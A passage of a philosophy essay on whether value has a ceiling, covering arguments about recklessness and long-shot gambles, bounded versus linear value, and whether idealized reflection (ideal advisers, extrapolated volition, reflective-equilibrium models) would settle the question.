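Wilkinson also argues that if one gamble is better than another, multiplying every prize by the same number should not reverse the order. Bounded functions of the number of lives do reverse it. For example, the person who preferred a sure 5*k* to a 10% chance of 1000*k* takes the gamble once both prizes are a million times smaller. Wilkinson shows that anyone who refuses long shots without such reversals must accept that, at some point, a tiny difference in probability matters more than any difference in the size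 of the prize.

The argument from scale is weaker against someone who thinks value itself levels off. Wilkinson assumes that an outcome's value is the total value of the lives in it, so twice as many equally good lives are worth twice as much. Someone who believes in a ceiling rejects that assumption, so they can agree that multiplying all the *values* by a million should change nothing without accepting that a million times as many lives have a million times the value.

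### The principles without exceptions

Russell replies that the principles behind these arguments count against recklessness when applied without exceptions. Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, gives a simple version of the problem for separability. Option H pays out a St Petersburg game if an extra coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, while option T does the opposite. The two options offer the same prizes with the same probabilities, so they are equally good. Now suppose the prizes are numbers of happy lives, and H is also happening in a distant galaxy, with the same coin and the same game.

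| | 0 lives | 2 lives | 4 lives | 8 lives | Larger prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H here, H far away | 50% | 0% | 25% | 12.5% | Same in both |
| T here, H far away | 0% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | Same in both |

T is now better by stochastic dominance, because it replaces a 50% chance of no lives with a 50% chance of two. The distant gamble has broken a tie between H and T, which separability does not allow. So people who care only about the number of happy lives cannot consistently accept both stochastic dominance and separability without exceptions, whether or not they are reckless.

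The Indus Valley argument has a related flaw. It depends on both stochastic dominance and reflection, but Russell proves from these two principles that recklessness is false, so the argument's premises are inconsistent.

One could restrict separability to gambles with finitely many outcomes, which keeps the principle consistent and still supports the argument for recklessness. But if distant events are irrelevant because our choices do not affect them, it is hard to see why they become relevant when they have infinitely many possible outcomes. Wilkinson agrees that the restriction is unsatisfactory. It would allow our choices today to depend on whether Queen Nefertiti once played the St Petersburg game.

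Russell also describes a bounded view that satisfies separability without exception. It puts separate ceilings on the value of nearby events and the value of distant events, then adds the two values to get the value of the world. Distant events therefore never affect a choice about nearby ones. The view also satisfies stochastic dominance and reflection, and it cannot be reckless because the sum has a ceiling too. So the Egyptology objection counts against a single ceiling on total value, but not against every kind of ceiling.

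This view requires giving up *compensation*, the principle that a large enough improvement in one place can make up for a loss in another. Once a distant galaxy is close to its ceiling, no number of extra happy lives there can make up for a large loss nearby. Moving people from one region to another can also make the world better or worse even if their lives go no differently, which Russell finds strange too.

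Wilkinson responds by restricting separability in a different way, to backgrounds that are probabilistically independent of the options, so that learning how today's choice turned out would give us no information about the background. This restriction fits the original thought about Egypt, and it avoids the contradiction because the nearby and distant gambles in the example depend on the same coin. The restricted principle and stochastic dominance still imply recklessness. Together they also imply almost every verdict of expected value theory, so they leave hardly any room for caution about risk.

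Wilkinson concedes that he can't defend the restricted principle by appealing to reflection over infinitely many possibilities, since that conflicts with recklessness. He proposes a weaker principle instead. It applies when every possible answer to a question leaves us comparing the same two gambles, with a constant amount of value added to every outcome of both. If one gamble is better whatever the answer, it is better overall. This seems reasonable if only differences in value matter to a comparison. But someone who believes that total value levels off denies that only differences matter, because they think the same extra lives add less value to a world that already contains many. Wilkinson's principle therefore makes recklessness more defensible, but it doesn't show that opponents of recklessness have made an error.

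Russell finds neither argument for recklessness persuasive, but he does not claim to have refuted recklessness. He thinks all the consistent views are very strange, and that it is too early to be confident in any of them.

### A ceiling on what?

Even if logic permits a ceiling, people who reflect might not find anything plausible to apply it to. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue along these lines in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*. They ask which moral views make it easy to reach a "mostly-great" future, one with more than half the value of the best feasible future. They call such views easygoing and the rest fussy. Linear views are fussy because, by their standards, a mostly-great future would have to use most of the reachable universe in nearly the best way.

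A ceiling on the value of the whole universe does not help much if, as they argue, value is still nearly linear over anything humanity can do. That near-linearity depends on the shape of the curve, but the reasoning about the Indus Valley leads to a similar conclusion for any value function with both a ceiling and a floor. The choice is again between a guaranteed, very good future in our solar system and a 0.001% chance of a near-best future. By the result that Wilkinson cites, the long shot wins by stochastic dominance if our uncertainty about the rest of the universe has a suitable shape, has a scale of at least 100,000 such solar systems, is independent of our choice, and includes very bad possibilities. A person with a universe-wide ceiling would then take the gamble, as a person with linear values would.

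The alternative is a ceiling on the *difference* that humanity makes, regardless of what exists elsewhere. If this ceiling is low enough, a flourishing solar system could come close to it. But Forethought objects that difference-making views violate stochastic dominance. Suppose that if we do nothing, the universe will contain 0 units of value if a coin lands heads and 10 if it lands tails. An intervention would add 11 on heads and subtract 9 on tails, leaving a total of 11 or 1. The intervention is better by stochastic dominance, since an equal chance of 11 or 1 is better than an equal chance of 10 or 0. But someone who counts improvements only up to a ceiling of 5, and losses in full, would value the intervention at half of 5 minus half of 9, or −2, and refuse it.

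Difference-making views must also combine good and bad things. One method is to put a ceiling on the total value of the goods and a floor under the total value of the bads, then add the two. If goods and bads count symmetrically, and one flourishing solar system is more than halfway to the ceiling, then one solar system's worth of misery is more than halfway to the floor. A civilisation that filled every reachable galaxy with happiness but put one part in 10^22 of its resources to bad uses would create about one solar system's worth of misery, and so fall short of a mostly-great future. The view is easygoing about the amount of good but extremely fussy about bad. It is even fussier if bads count for more than goods or have no floor.

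The other method is to subtract the bads from the goods first and apply the ceiling to the result. This does make a mostly-great future easy to reach, but it leads to what Forethought calls scale-tipping. A million galaxies of good things and a million galaxies of equally weighty bad things cancel out, leaving a future no better than extinction. Adding one flourishing solar system then makes the future mostly great. It seems implausible that such a small change could matter so much.

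Setting a lower limit on the value of bad futures makes things worse. In a world near that limit, a view that adds up goods and bads separately could recommend creating any amount of further misery for a little happiness. Without the limit, a view that subtracts the bads from the goods can favour human extinction, because a small chance of a terrible future outweighs a large chance of a wonderful one.

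Defenders of a low ceiling can reply with a view that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng originally proposed, on which the value of a population is its average welfare multiplied by a function that levels off as the population grows. This avoids scale-tipping, because one more happy solar system barely changes the average across two million galaxies. But like other views based on averages, it makes distant, unaffected lives relevant again.

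A different reply could draw on Russell's view with separate ceilings for different regions. This view can place a low ceiling on the value of what happens in humanity's part of the universe, and it satisfies stochastic dominance because it ranks whole outcomes rather than differences from doing nothing. But a defender would have to say where one region ends and another begins, and would still have to choose between the two ways of combining goods and bads.

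Forethought concludes that there is little reason to expect people's views to become more easygoing, even after much more reflection. This conclusion is about whether values are satiable in resources, not whether they are bounded. Many of the views that Forethought calls fussy have an upper bound, but humanity would never approach it, or would reach it only by eliminating almost everything bad.

The argument also relies on judgements about which implications are too implausible to accept. Someone may be less sure that scale-tipping is absurd than that a guaranteed excellent future beats a 0.001% chance of a near-best one. That person can keep the low ceiling and accept scale-tipping. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves say that preferring such a gamble seems bizarre.

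People who remained uncertain between these views would not necessarily agree on what to do either. Forethought compares a cautious option with an ambitious one:

| Option | Near-best future | Flourishing solar system | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Ambitious | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

Someone who gives equal credence to an unbounded view and two bounded ones must decide how much is at stake on each. If they treat the gap between extinction and the best feasible future as equally large on every view, the cautious option is far better. If they scale the views so that each one's values vary equally widely, the cautious option is only slightly better. If they compare the views in pairs, looking for outcomes on which two views seem to agree, the ambitious option is far better. Forethought finds the last two methods more plausible, but does not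 draw a strong conclusion about how to make these comparisons.

### What a reflecting person can still reject

A person who accepts stochastic dominance and transitivity has several consistent positions left. Russell lists most of them, with what each one costs.

| Premise rejected | View this allows | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection over infinitely many possibilities | Unbounded value | Can judge an option better while knowing that no answer to some question would support that judgement |
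| Irrelevance of a fixed background | A ceiling on total value | Distant history can affect present choices |
| Compensation between regions | A separate ceiling for each region | A galaxy can run out of room for more value |
| The sure-thing principle, even in finite cases | Ignoring tiny probabilities, or weighting risk separately | More information can be harmful in simple cases |
| Comparability of simple gambles | Long shots neither better nor worse than sure goods | No guidance about long shots |

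The last position comes from the philosopher Christian Tarsney, who argues that stochastic dominance is the only requirement on choices between gambles. If so, accepting a reckless gamble and refusing it can both be permissible.

None of these rejections involves a contradiction or a false belief about the world. The proofs show which combinations of principles are impossible, so they force some people to change their minds. Someone who cares only about the number of happy lives and accepts both stochastic dominance and full separability has to give something up. But they could restrict separability and keep unbounded value, or keep separability and adopt a ceiling on the value of each region.

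Reflecting people might still converge if nearly all of them found the same unwelcome implication easiest to accept. Their agreement would then depend on what people are like, since each of these positions is logically consistent. Specialists who know the same proofs do not yet agree. Wilkinson finds recklessness easier to accept than letting ancient Egypt affect his choices, while Russell will not commit to any of the consistent views. Neither philosopher has completed an ideal process of reflection, so their disagreement is only weak evidence about where such a process would end.

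## Is wanting only so much an error to correct or a value to keep?

Suppose someone knows that one rescue plan would save a thousand lives and another would save a million, but cares only slightly more about the larger rescue. This attitude doesn't rest on a false belief. If an idealization procedure treats it as a bias, the procedure will strengthen the person's concern for scale until the larger rescue matters a thousand times as much as the smaller one, and the person will end up with linear values. If the procedure treats the attitude as part of what the person cares about, they are more likely to end up with bounded values. The procedure's designer has to choose between these treatments before the person begins to reflect.

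### What counts as a bias

When there is an independent truth, a bias is a tendency to miss it in the same direction each time. A person who guesses that a crowd of 2,000 contains 500 people has made an error, which counting would reveal. Idealizing subjectivists cannot define biases about value this way, because they do not believe there is an independent truth about value. The person with the two rescue plans might be failing to imagine a million lives, or might imagine them well enough and find that their concern has a limit. Both descriptions could fit everything the person says and does.

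In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) suggest that extrapolation may have the advantage of simplifying a person's values, replacing accidental products of culture and evolution with more considered and consistent ones. They ask whether someone who could choose their own preferences would still demand regular doses of ice cream. One could ask the same about being content with a single flourishing solar system. But evolution and culture also gave us our concern for other people's lives, so an accidental origin doesn't by itself disqualify an attitude.

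Muehlhauser and Helm also suggest that neuroscience could help identify human values. The brain seems to contain several systems for valuing things, including a deliberate one that works out consequences and a cruder one that repeats whatever worked before. Researchers might extract a consistent value function from the deliberate system and treat the rest as interference. If weak concern for scale came from the cruder system, this method would remove it. However, they favour the deliberate system because it may be the one we would endorse on reflection, and whether we would endorse it depends on how we reflect. They leave open which extrapolation procedure to use and why.

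Even a procedure that never mentions bias must specify how much weight simple theories get. Linear value is simple because each equally good life adds the same amount. A ceiling requires a curve, a scale for the curve, and an account of what it applies to. Giving more weight to simplicity will therefore tend to favour linear value, while giving more weight to particular judgements, such as the refusal to stake a flourishing solar system on a 0.001% chance, will tend to favour a ceiling.

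These are only tendencies. Savage's axioms are fairly simple too, and they imply a ceiling. The particular judgement that ancient Egypt is irrelevant to our choices counts against a ceiling on total value. The designer must therefore decide what should be simple, which judgements deserve the most loyalty, and how to trade simplicity against loyalty to those judgements.

On idealizing subjectivism, the predictive success of simple curves in science is no reason to prefer a simple extrapolation of human values. A statistician may prefer a straight line through scattered points to a complicated curve because simple curves have often predicted later points better, but on this view there are no later points for an extrapolation of values to predict.

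### Choices too small to tell

Perhaps the procedure could infer the answer from what the person already values. But de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that behaviour reveals only some of a person's values. For example, he does not want a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had a chance to show it.

His solution is to infer values from other values. If Miriam wants to avoid the flu and believes a vaccine will help, we can predict that she will value being vaccinated. On his proposal, the value of an outcome is its intrinsic value plus the expected difference it makes to other things the person cares about. This lets us predict attitudes to unprecedented events, including catastrophes, because we know how much damage they would do.

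With this method, we can work out that Miriam would want to prevent a disaster that killed a billion people. But if she cares about lives for their own sake, we cannot work out whether she would think two billion deaths twice as bad. The formula takes intrinsic values as an input, and the dispute is about whether those values have a ceiling.

People's actual choices are poor evidence about this input because they involve small amounts. When *x* is small, the bounded function 1 − e^(−x/k) is approximately

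x/k − x²/(2k²).

At a thousandth of *k*, the curve is only 0.05% below the straight line x/k. To detect the difference, we could offer someone a guaranteed amount of a good and ask for the smallest chance of getting twice as much that they would accept instead. The table shows the answer for three value functions.

| Size of the sure good | Linear | Logarithmic | Bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| k/1000 | 50% | 50.025% | 50.025% |
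| k/10 | 50% | 52.3% | 52.5% |
| k | 50% | 63.1% | 73.1% |
| 5k | 50% | 74.7% | 99.3% |

If *k* is a million lives, and the largest choice a person ever makes concerns a thousand, we would have to distinguish a threshold of 50% from one of 50.025%. Nobody chooses that consistently. Even a perfect measurement of the bend would not reveal a ceiling, because the logarithmic function, which has no ceiling, bends by almost exactly the same amount at this scale. The bounded and logarithmic functions first differ in a term proportional to x³.

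If *k* were much smaller, say a hundred lives, we would see the curve bend in people's ordinary choices, but it would still be hard to tell whether it levelled off or kept rising slowly. We could also ask people about billions of galaxies, but their answers would be the same intuitions that we need the procedure to evaluate.

### Who chooses the procedure?

If a person's choices don't settle which idealization procedure to use, defenders of idealization need another reason to prefer one. They could look for a standard that applies to everyone, whatever their attitudes, or they could use the person's own attitudes to reflection or the attitudes the person would have after reflecting.

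Full information is the most promising universal standard, but people who know all the same facts and proofs can still disagree about whether value has a ceiling. The standard is promising because it would stop someone who mistakes petrol for gin from drinking it. It also seems complete, since someone who knows every fact and proof has no reason to wait for another discovery before deciding what to value.

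Adding more ideal traits brings back the earlier problem. Someone who vividly imagines each of a million lives may feel that each matters as much as the first, while someone who calmly surveys the whole population may feel that a million is already plenty. One mind may not be able to do both perfectly at once, and if it can't, it isn't clear which state should count for more.

A fully informed mind would also be very unlike a human one. It might grasp the difference between 10^5,000 and 10^5,001 years as easily as we grasp the difference between one year and ten. Such a mind could show us something about our values that we are too limited to see, or it could be a different creature with different values. If we gave an ant full information, we would hardly treat the resulting mind as an authority on what the ant had wanted.

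The other natural option is to use the person's actual view of how to reflect. Yudkowsky's definition partly does this, since it is based on what people would want if they were more the people they wished they were. Suppose two people both feel that one flourishing solar system would be enough. One is ashamed of this and wishes they cared equally about every further life. The other is proud of it and regards an endless appetite for more as greed. If each becomes the person they wish to be, the first will have linear values and the second will have bounded ones.

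It is unclear why the ashamed person's wish to care more should take priority over their original feeling that enough is enough, since they actually have both attitudes. Many people are also torn about how to reflect, not only about what to value. Someone may admire simple theories one day and distrust them the next.

People can also be wrong about how they want to reflect. Someone might endorse a procedure that favours simplicity and then learn that it would lead them to risk everything for a 0.001% chance of a near-best future. They could take this as a discovery about their values or as a reason to abandon the procedure. But if their initial endorsement settles the matter, they can't abandon it.

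A procedure for idealizing human values has to specify how to make people better informed and more thoughtful, so we can't identify the right one by asking what they would choose if they already were. We could add advisers to check each step, and more advisers to check the first ones, but no number of checks seems like the obvious place to stop, because any finite procedure could contain an error that a longer one would catch.

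### Approving of oneself

One could stop the regress by requiring only that the person who comes out of a procedure endorse having gone through it. This requirement is too easy to meet. Someone brainwashed into caring about nothing except paperclips would probably be glad of the brainwashing, because it led them to make paperclips.

The same thing happens with bounded and linear values. Suppose an agent must choose the value function of its successor, which will then face the earlier choice between a sure 5*k* and a 10% chance of 1000*k*. The agent uses its own current value function to rank possible successors by the expected value of what they would do.

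| Agent choosing | Bounded successor takes the sure thing | Linear successor takes the gamble | Successor preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | 0.993 | 0.1 | Bounded |
| Linear | 5 | 100 | Linear |

This result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. As long as expected values are finite and the successors differ only in what they choose, a successor with the agent's own value function will choose whatever the agent thinks best, so other successors might sometimes do as well but never better. A bounded agent and a linear agent can therefore both examine the alternatives without error and decide to stay as they are, and neither would change its mind on learning that the other also approves of itself.

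When a linear agent faces infinite gambles, some of its expected values may be infinite, so it may be unable to rank its possible successors. It may even disapprove of an exact copy of itself. Suppose it is about to receive the winnings from a St Petersburg game, and its successor will then be able to exchange them for a fresh game by giving up a year of happy life. A linear successor will make the exchange whatever the winnings are, so the agent knows in advance that it will end up with a fresh game minus one year. By stochastic dominance, this is worse than keeping the winnings from the original game, so the agent would prefer a successor that refused to exchange.

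A bounded agent avoids this problem, but that doesn't give the linear agent a good reason to adopt a ceiling. A bounded successor would do far worse by the linear agent's standards in ordinary gambles, such as the one in the table. The linear agent could instead keep its values and commit its successor to never exchanging the winnings.

Real people don't rank their possible future selves by a precise value function, and they sometimes welcome changes in what they care about. A person who is unsure about their values may want to be persuaded. But if they would approve of their new values whether those values had a ceiling or were linear, then their approval is no evidence that they reached the right endpoint.

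### The ideal adviser

Philosophers discussed these problems before Yudkowsky's proposal, in a debate about what is good for an individual person. *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati 1995) calls one family of views Ideal Advisor theories. They hold that something is good for you if a fully informed version of you would want you to pursue it. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post on LessWrong, explains why the ideal self has to be an adviser. Someone who wants to see a film should look up the session times. Their fully informed self already knows the times and doesn't want to look them up, but would advise them to.

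Loeb (1995) finds two intuitions behind theories that define a person's good by what they would want if fully informed. One is that a person's good must be connected to what motivates them. The other is that our fully informed motivations improve on our uninformed ones.

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) challenges the idea of improvement. We trust people to tell the time if they are well placed to find it out. It would be natural to trust fully informed people about value for the same reason, but idealizers can't say this. *Against Utilitarianism*, another LessWrong post, points out that they typically don't think idealized responses track independent facts about value.

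Idealizers have a good reason to correct someone who mistakes petrol for gin: the person already wants gin, and the information helps them get it. This reasoning doesn't apply to someone who knows how many lives are at stake and has only limited concern for them. To call stronger concern an improvement, we would need to know that the person's deeper aim was to value every life equally, however many there were.

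J. David Velleman raised a different problem in 1988. Presenting the same facts in different ways can change what a person wants. An adviser could learn about a million lives through a million biographies or through a single figure in a table. Both could convey the number accurately, but the biographies might encourage the thought that each life adds as much as the last, while the table might make a million and two million seem much alike. Requiring the adviser to have "full information" does not specify which method to use.

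David Sobel's 1994 objections concern the adviser's point of view. People's outlooks change during their lives, so each person has many possible ideal advisers, who may disagree. Someone's idealized self at 20 might want as many more years of life as possible, while their idealized self at 80 might think a few more good years would be enough.

Sobel also argues that an adviser can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can make it impossible to experience another without prejudice. The adviser would need to live each life, with its memory wiped in between, and then recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life from a new point of view may be very different from living it, and the process might drive the adviser mad. The problem would be extreme for an adviser comparing 10,000 happy years with a million. After living both, its sense of how much is enough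 might have little to do with ours.

His final objection is that an adviser used to near-perfection might conclude that its ordinary self would be better off dead, much as we might judge our own lives after a severe brain injury. For someone who wants only so much, the similar worry is that the adviser will judge how much is enough by the standards of its own near-perfect condition.

Several of these objections rest on the idea that our limits are part of what makes us value things as we do. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's claim that the limitations removed by idealization "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". For example, the sense that some amount of good is enough may come from having short lives and being able to pay attention to only a few people at once. Removing those limits might also remove that sense, without showing that it was mistaken.

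Rosati's objections concern the authority of a fully informed self. We sometimes have to choose between a religious life and a secular one, or between a life in the arts and a life in business, and whichever we choose, we will come to value some of what it contains. It is hard to see which of these future selves should judge between the lives. Norlin's (1995) review of her article reports her argument that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. What a fully informed self wants may lack this connection if its concerns are very different from the person's own.

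### What defenders say

Yudkowsky replied to Sobel in the discussion of *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. He suggested that the idea of the ordinary self being better off dead comes from judging outcomes as gains or losses relative to one's present position. Such judgements are inconsistent, because experimenters can use them to lead people into circular preferences. Extrapolation would have to replace them with judgements about whole outcomes, and an adviser who made those would no longer see an ordinary life as a terrible loss. This is a reasonable answer to Sobel, but it leaves open whether the new judgements would put an upper limit on how valuable an outcome could be.

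Yudkowsky also denied that an adviser must adopt the desires of every life it considers. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was an excellent idea, but he does not want his extrapolated volition to treat that craving as a reason to give him heroin. He wants it to judge the addicted life by something closer to his current values. Similarly, a person who had lived a million blissful years might crave the next year as strongly as the first, but that craving would not show that value grows without limit. However, our current values may give no clear answer about a million years, so the adviser would have to extend them somehow.

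The post argues that extrapolated volition has to meet a lower standard than an Ideal Advisor theory. A theory that defines a person's good must give a plausible answer in every case, while a practical method for finding out what people value only has to be accurate enough. The lower standard helps when different procedures lead to similar conclusions, but it helps less with the question of whether values have a ceiling, because bounded and linear values can imply opposite answers about whether to risk extinction.

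Others defend the philosophical theory directly. Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* replies to Rosati by treating a person's ideals as part of their motivations. On this view, someone's hope to become more or less easily satisfied is already one of the attitudes that information acts on. The adviser therefore need not ignore it, but must still weigh it against the person's other attitudes. Fumagalli's *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2025) gives a qualified defence of the related view that a person's welfare consists in satisfying their informed preferences.

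### A vote or a trustee

If one person has many equally good ideal selves, philosophers can try to combine them or choose between them. Someone who cares about the environment might have one ideal self who becomes a marine biologist and another who becomes a violent eco-terrorist, each well informed, consistent, and appalled by the other. Similarly, a person might have one ideal self with a ceiling on how much they want and another with linear values, who values each additional unit of a good as much as the last.

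Preferring the self closest to the person as they are now may not settle the choice, because closeness can be measured in different ways, such as by how many existing values each self keeps or by how strong those values are. And if a line and a gentle curve fit the person's small-scale choices equally well, neither self is clearly closer.

One proposed solution is to let all the ideal selves vote on what the actual person should do. The post on Ideal Advisor theories, building on an idea of Nick Bostrom's, similarly suggests that extrapolated volition could simulate versions of the person who have developed along different paths and let them vote and trade in a kind of parliament. This deals with Sobel's problem of many voices and avoids wiping anyone's memory, because no single adviser has to live every life.

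The result depends on the voting rule. Suppose half the selves have the bounded function and half have linear values. They must rank a sure 5*k*, a 50% chance of 50*k*, and a 10% chance of 1000*k*. The bounded selves rank them in that order, and the linear selves rank them in reverse. If each self gives two points to its first choice and one to its second, all three options tie.

Counting strength of preference breaks the tie, but someone must first decide how to compare the two groups' scales. If both groups assign 0 to getting nothing and 1 to getting 1000*k*, the average value is about 0.5 for the sure thing and 0.1 for the 10% gamble. If the scales are matched on the value of very small amounts, the averages are about 3 for the sure thing and 50 for the gamble. Both methods treat the groups equally in some sense, but they rank the options differently.

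Even if the vote had a clear winner, the person might have little reason to care about the result. Ordinary people could not work it out, and the selves who supported the winning option might have done so for incompatible reasons. This is awkward for subjectivists, who think what is good for people should be connected to what could motivate them.

The alternative is for the actual person to look over all the ideal selves and choose one as a trustee, who then decides what is best for them. It may seem strange to let the least informed person choose. Defenders reply that the reasons to idealize were ignorance and inconsistency, and that every candidate is already free of both. On this view, the candidates are equally qualified, so the choice between them is up to the actual person.

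A trustee gives a definite answer about the ceiling only if the person would make a definite choice. People might be shown two possible versions of themselves, one who would be satisfied with one flourishing solar system and another who would always want more. Some would feel immediately that one version was right. Others might choose differently depending on which version they met first.

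## Can the order of arguments change where reflection ends?

Two copies of the same person could encounter the same books, arguments and experiences in a different order and end up with very different values. Ordinary life suggests this is possible. Someone takes a job in a new city, makes friends there who care about animals, reads what they are reading and becomes an activist. Ten years later, the same books might not have moved that person. If careful reflection also depends on order, the question of what a person would want after considering everything may have more than one answer.

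*A couple of quick points about “reflective equilibrium”*, a 2013 comment on LessWrong, separates two uses of the term. Philosophers usually mean a temporary fit among someone's judgements, which the next argument may upset. Yudkowsky and others on the site meant a final state that a person reaches after considering every possible moral argument. The comment points out that we don't know whether each person has exactly one such state. There could be several, depending on the order of the arguments, or none, if the person keeps drifting between views as they revisit arguments they have already heard.

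### Two arguments in two orders

A toy model with made-up numbers shows how the order of arguments could decide whether someone's values have a ceiling. A person has two intuitions: that more is always better, with weight 6, and that long-shot gambles are a mistake, with weight 5. They will hear two arguments. The scale argument supports the first intuition, perhaps by pointing out that being alive matters as much to the millionth person as to the first. The risk argument supports the second, perhaps by pointing out that someone with linear values would stake a flourishing solar system on a 0.001% chance of a large enough gain.

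Each argument adds 2 to the strength of the intuition it supports. After each one, the person dismisses the weaker intuition as a bias, and later arguments for a dismissed intuition add nothing.

| Order | More is better, against long shots: after one argument | After both | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale argument first | 8 to 5 | 8 to 5 | Unbounded |
| Risk argument first | 6 to 7 | 6 to 7 | Bounded |
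| Both weighed together | – | 8 to 7 | Unbounded |

The person who hears the risk argument first ends up with bounded values, although the two arguments together favour unbounded ones. Adding the same numbers in a different order can't change the total, so the difference must come from dismissing an intuition before hearing both arguments. If the person had treated 6 to 7 as a provisional score, the scale argument would have changed it to 8 to 7.

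Order matters here only because the intuitions start out nearly balanced. If the starting weights were 9 and 5, the risk argument would bring the score to 9 to 7, and the person would end up with unbounded values whichever argument came first. In general, the first argument can reverse the result only if it adds more than the gap between the two intuitions. Order is therefore more likely to matter for someone strongly drawn to both sides of the dispute about a ceiling than for someone who has always found one side absurd.

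Dismissing an argument early is sometimes reasonable. A physicist who is satisfied that perpetual motion is impossible need not weigh each new design from scratch, because that confidence rests on experiments other people can repeat. Someone who has decided whether long shots are worth taking can also explain away the opposite intuition, either as a failure to grasp large numbers or as a habit formed on small prizes. But each of these explanations seems good mainly to people who already hold the view it supports.

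### Hearing everything before deciding

In the toy model, hearing all the arguments before dismissing anything gives a score of 8 to 7 in either order, because each argument has the same force whenever the person hears it. Suppose instead that the second argument adds only half a point because the first has already shaped how the person sees the question. Hearing the scale argument first now gives 8 to 5.5, and hearing the risk argument first gives 6.5 to 7. The endpoints differ again, even though the person never dismisses an intuition. Experiments can test how often real people's judgements shift like this.

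The remedy also needs a complete list of arguments. A second risk argument of the same strength would change the joint score from 8–7 to 8–9, and the verdict from unbounded to bounded. Someone who had heard every argument published by 2020 would have missed Russell and Isaacs's proof about the St Petersburg gamble, which appeared in 2021. An idealization procedure could in principle include arguments that nobody has thought of yet. But if there are infinitely many, there is no last argument after which to decide.

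A harder problem is that some of what a person must learn to be fully informed would change how they judge it. A novel might contain no falsehoods or bad logic but still regularly turn altruistic readers into egoists. An altruist can resolve to reserve judgement while reading it, but they will eventually judge with the mind they have after reading. Skipping the novel would avoid this but leave them less than fully informed.

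New concepts can have a similar effect. Someone who learns early to calculate expected values may come to see refusing one of the devil's trades as a mistake in arithmetic. Someone who first learns to think of a civilisation as a story that can be complete may find it strange to want more of it without limit. Each can learn the other's concept later, but will fit it into an established way of thinking. Even if a person could in principle know every fact, they could not meet every important idea with a mind that no other idea had shaped, because only one can come first.

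One could make many copies of the person and give each the arguments in a different order, though ten arguments already allow 3,628,800 orders. If nearly all the copies reached the same endpoint, order would hardly matter. If they disagreed, someone would have to decide how to combine their verdicts, which raises again the problems with letting ideal selves vote. In the toy model, the two possible orders lead to different endpoints, so the copies would split evenly.

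It is hard to justify favoring one order over the others. Some ideas have to come before others, since nobody can follow the St Petersburg argument without understanding expected value, but that doesn't settle whether the scale argument should come before the risk argument. Putting the strongest argument first would require a measure of strength that doesn't itself depend on order. Using the sequence in which philosophers discovered the arguments would make the choice depend on historical accident. If the person chose the order, they would be choosing blindly unless they knew where each one led, in which case they would in effect be choosing an endpoint. An idealizing subjectivist also can't rank the orders by how reliably they lead to an independent truth about value.

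One reply is that full information would include the fact that other orders lead to different values. The person with bounded values could learn that a copy who heard the scale argument first ended up with unbounded ones. This might persuade them to return to their original intuitions and weigh everything again. But they might instead conclude that the copy was unlucky enough to fall for a bias early on, and the copy could think the same about them.

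### Scoring a reflective equilibrium

Philosophers have disagreed since the 1970s about whether reflective equilibrium leads different people to the same views. Until recently they had little to test, because they described the method mostly in metaphors. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021), Beisbart, Betz and Brun turned the method into a model that a computer can run.

The model has a fixed list of sentences and their negations, linked by valid arguments. A person's commitments are the sentences they accept, which may contain hidden contradictions but never both a sentence and its negation. Their theory is a consistent set of principles from the same list, together with whatever follows from them. The model scores each combination of commitments and theory in three ways:

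- *Account* measures how well the theory fits the commitments. There is a penalty of 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and of 0.3 for each implication that the person has not accepted.
- *Systematicity* rewards a theory for having few principles with many implications. The penalty is the number of principles beyond the first, divided by the number of sentences the theory implies.
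- *Faithfulness* measures how much the person has kept of their starting point. There is a penalty of 1 for each initial commitment that they have dropped or reversed, and none for adding new ones.

For account and faithfulness, the model divides the total penalty by the number of sentences, not counting negations. It then squares each of the three results and subtracts it from 1. The overall score is a weighted average, and in their main examples Beisbart and colleagues use

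0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness.

These measures are rough. For example, *Trivial Endpoints* points out that a theory with only one principle gets the maximum score for systematicity no matter how little follows from it.

One of the examples has seven sentences. Sentence 1 implies 3, 4, 5 and the negation of 6, while sentence 2 implies 5, 6, 7 and the negation of 4. Beisbart and colleagues leave the sentences abstract, but we could read sentence 1 as "value is linear" and sentence 2 as "value has a ceiling". Sentence 5 could then be a judgement both views support, such as "one flourishing civilisation is better than none".

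Suppose a person starts out accepting sentences 3 to 7. These are consistent, but neither of the two big principles implies them all. The model chooses the best theory for the current commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and continues until neither step changes anything. Applying the formula at each step gives these scores:

| Step | Principles | Commitments | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
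| Choose a theory | 2, 3 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0.970 |
| Revise commitments | 2, 3 | 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, not 1, not 4 | 0.987 |
| Revise the theory | 2 | 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, not 1, not 4 | 0.991 |
| Revise commitments | 2 | 2, 5, 6, 7, not 1, not 4 | 0.992 |

The person gives up sentence 3 and reverses sentence 4. This loses a little faithfulness but gives them a theory in which a single principle implies everything they now accept. We interpret this change as coming to believe in a ceiling.

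But at the first step, the theory with principles 1 and 7 tied with the one with principles 2 and 3, and the model breaks ties at random. If it had picked principles 1 and 7, the person would have ended up with sentence 1 as their only principle, also with a score of 0.992. Replacing one initial commitment, sentence 6, with its negation breaks the tie and leaves sentence 1 as the only best answer.

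### Fixed points and global optima

The process stops at what Beisbart and colleagues call a fixed point, where no change to the theory alone or to the commitments alone would raise the score. A global optimum is a combination of theory and commitments with the highest possible score. A fixed point can fall short of this because reaching a better combination might require changing both parts at once. A walker in fog who can check the ground only along north–south and east–west lines has a similar problem. On a narrow ridge that climbs towards the north-east, every step along those lines leads downhill, so the walker stops well below the summit.

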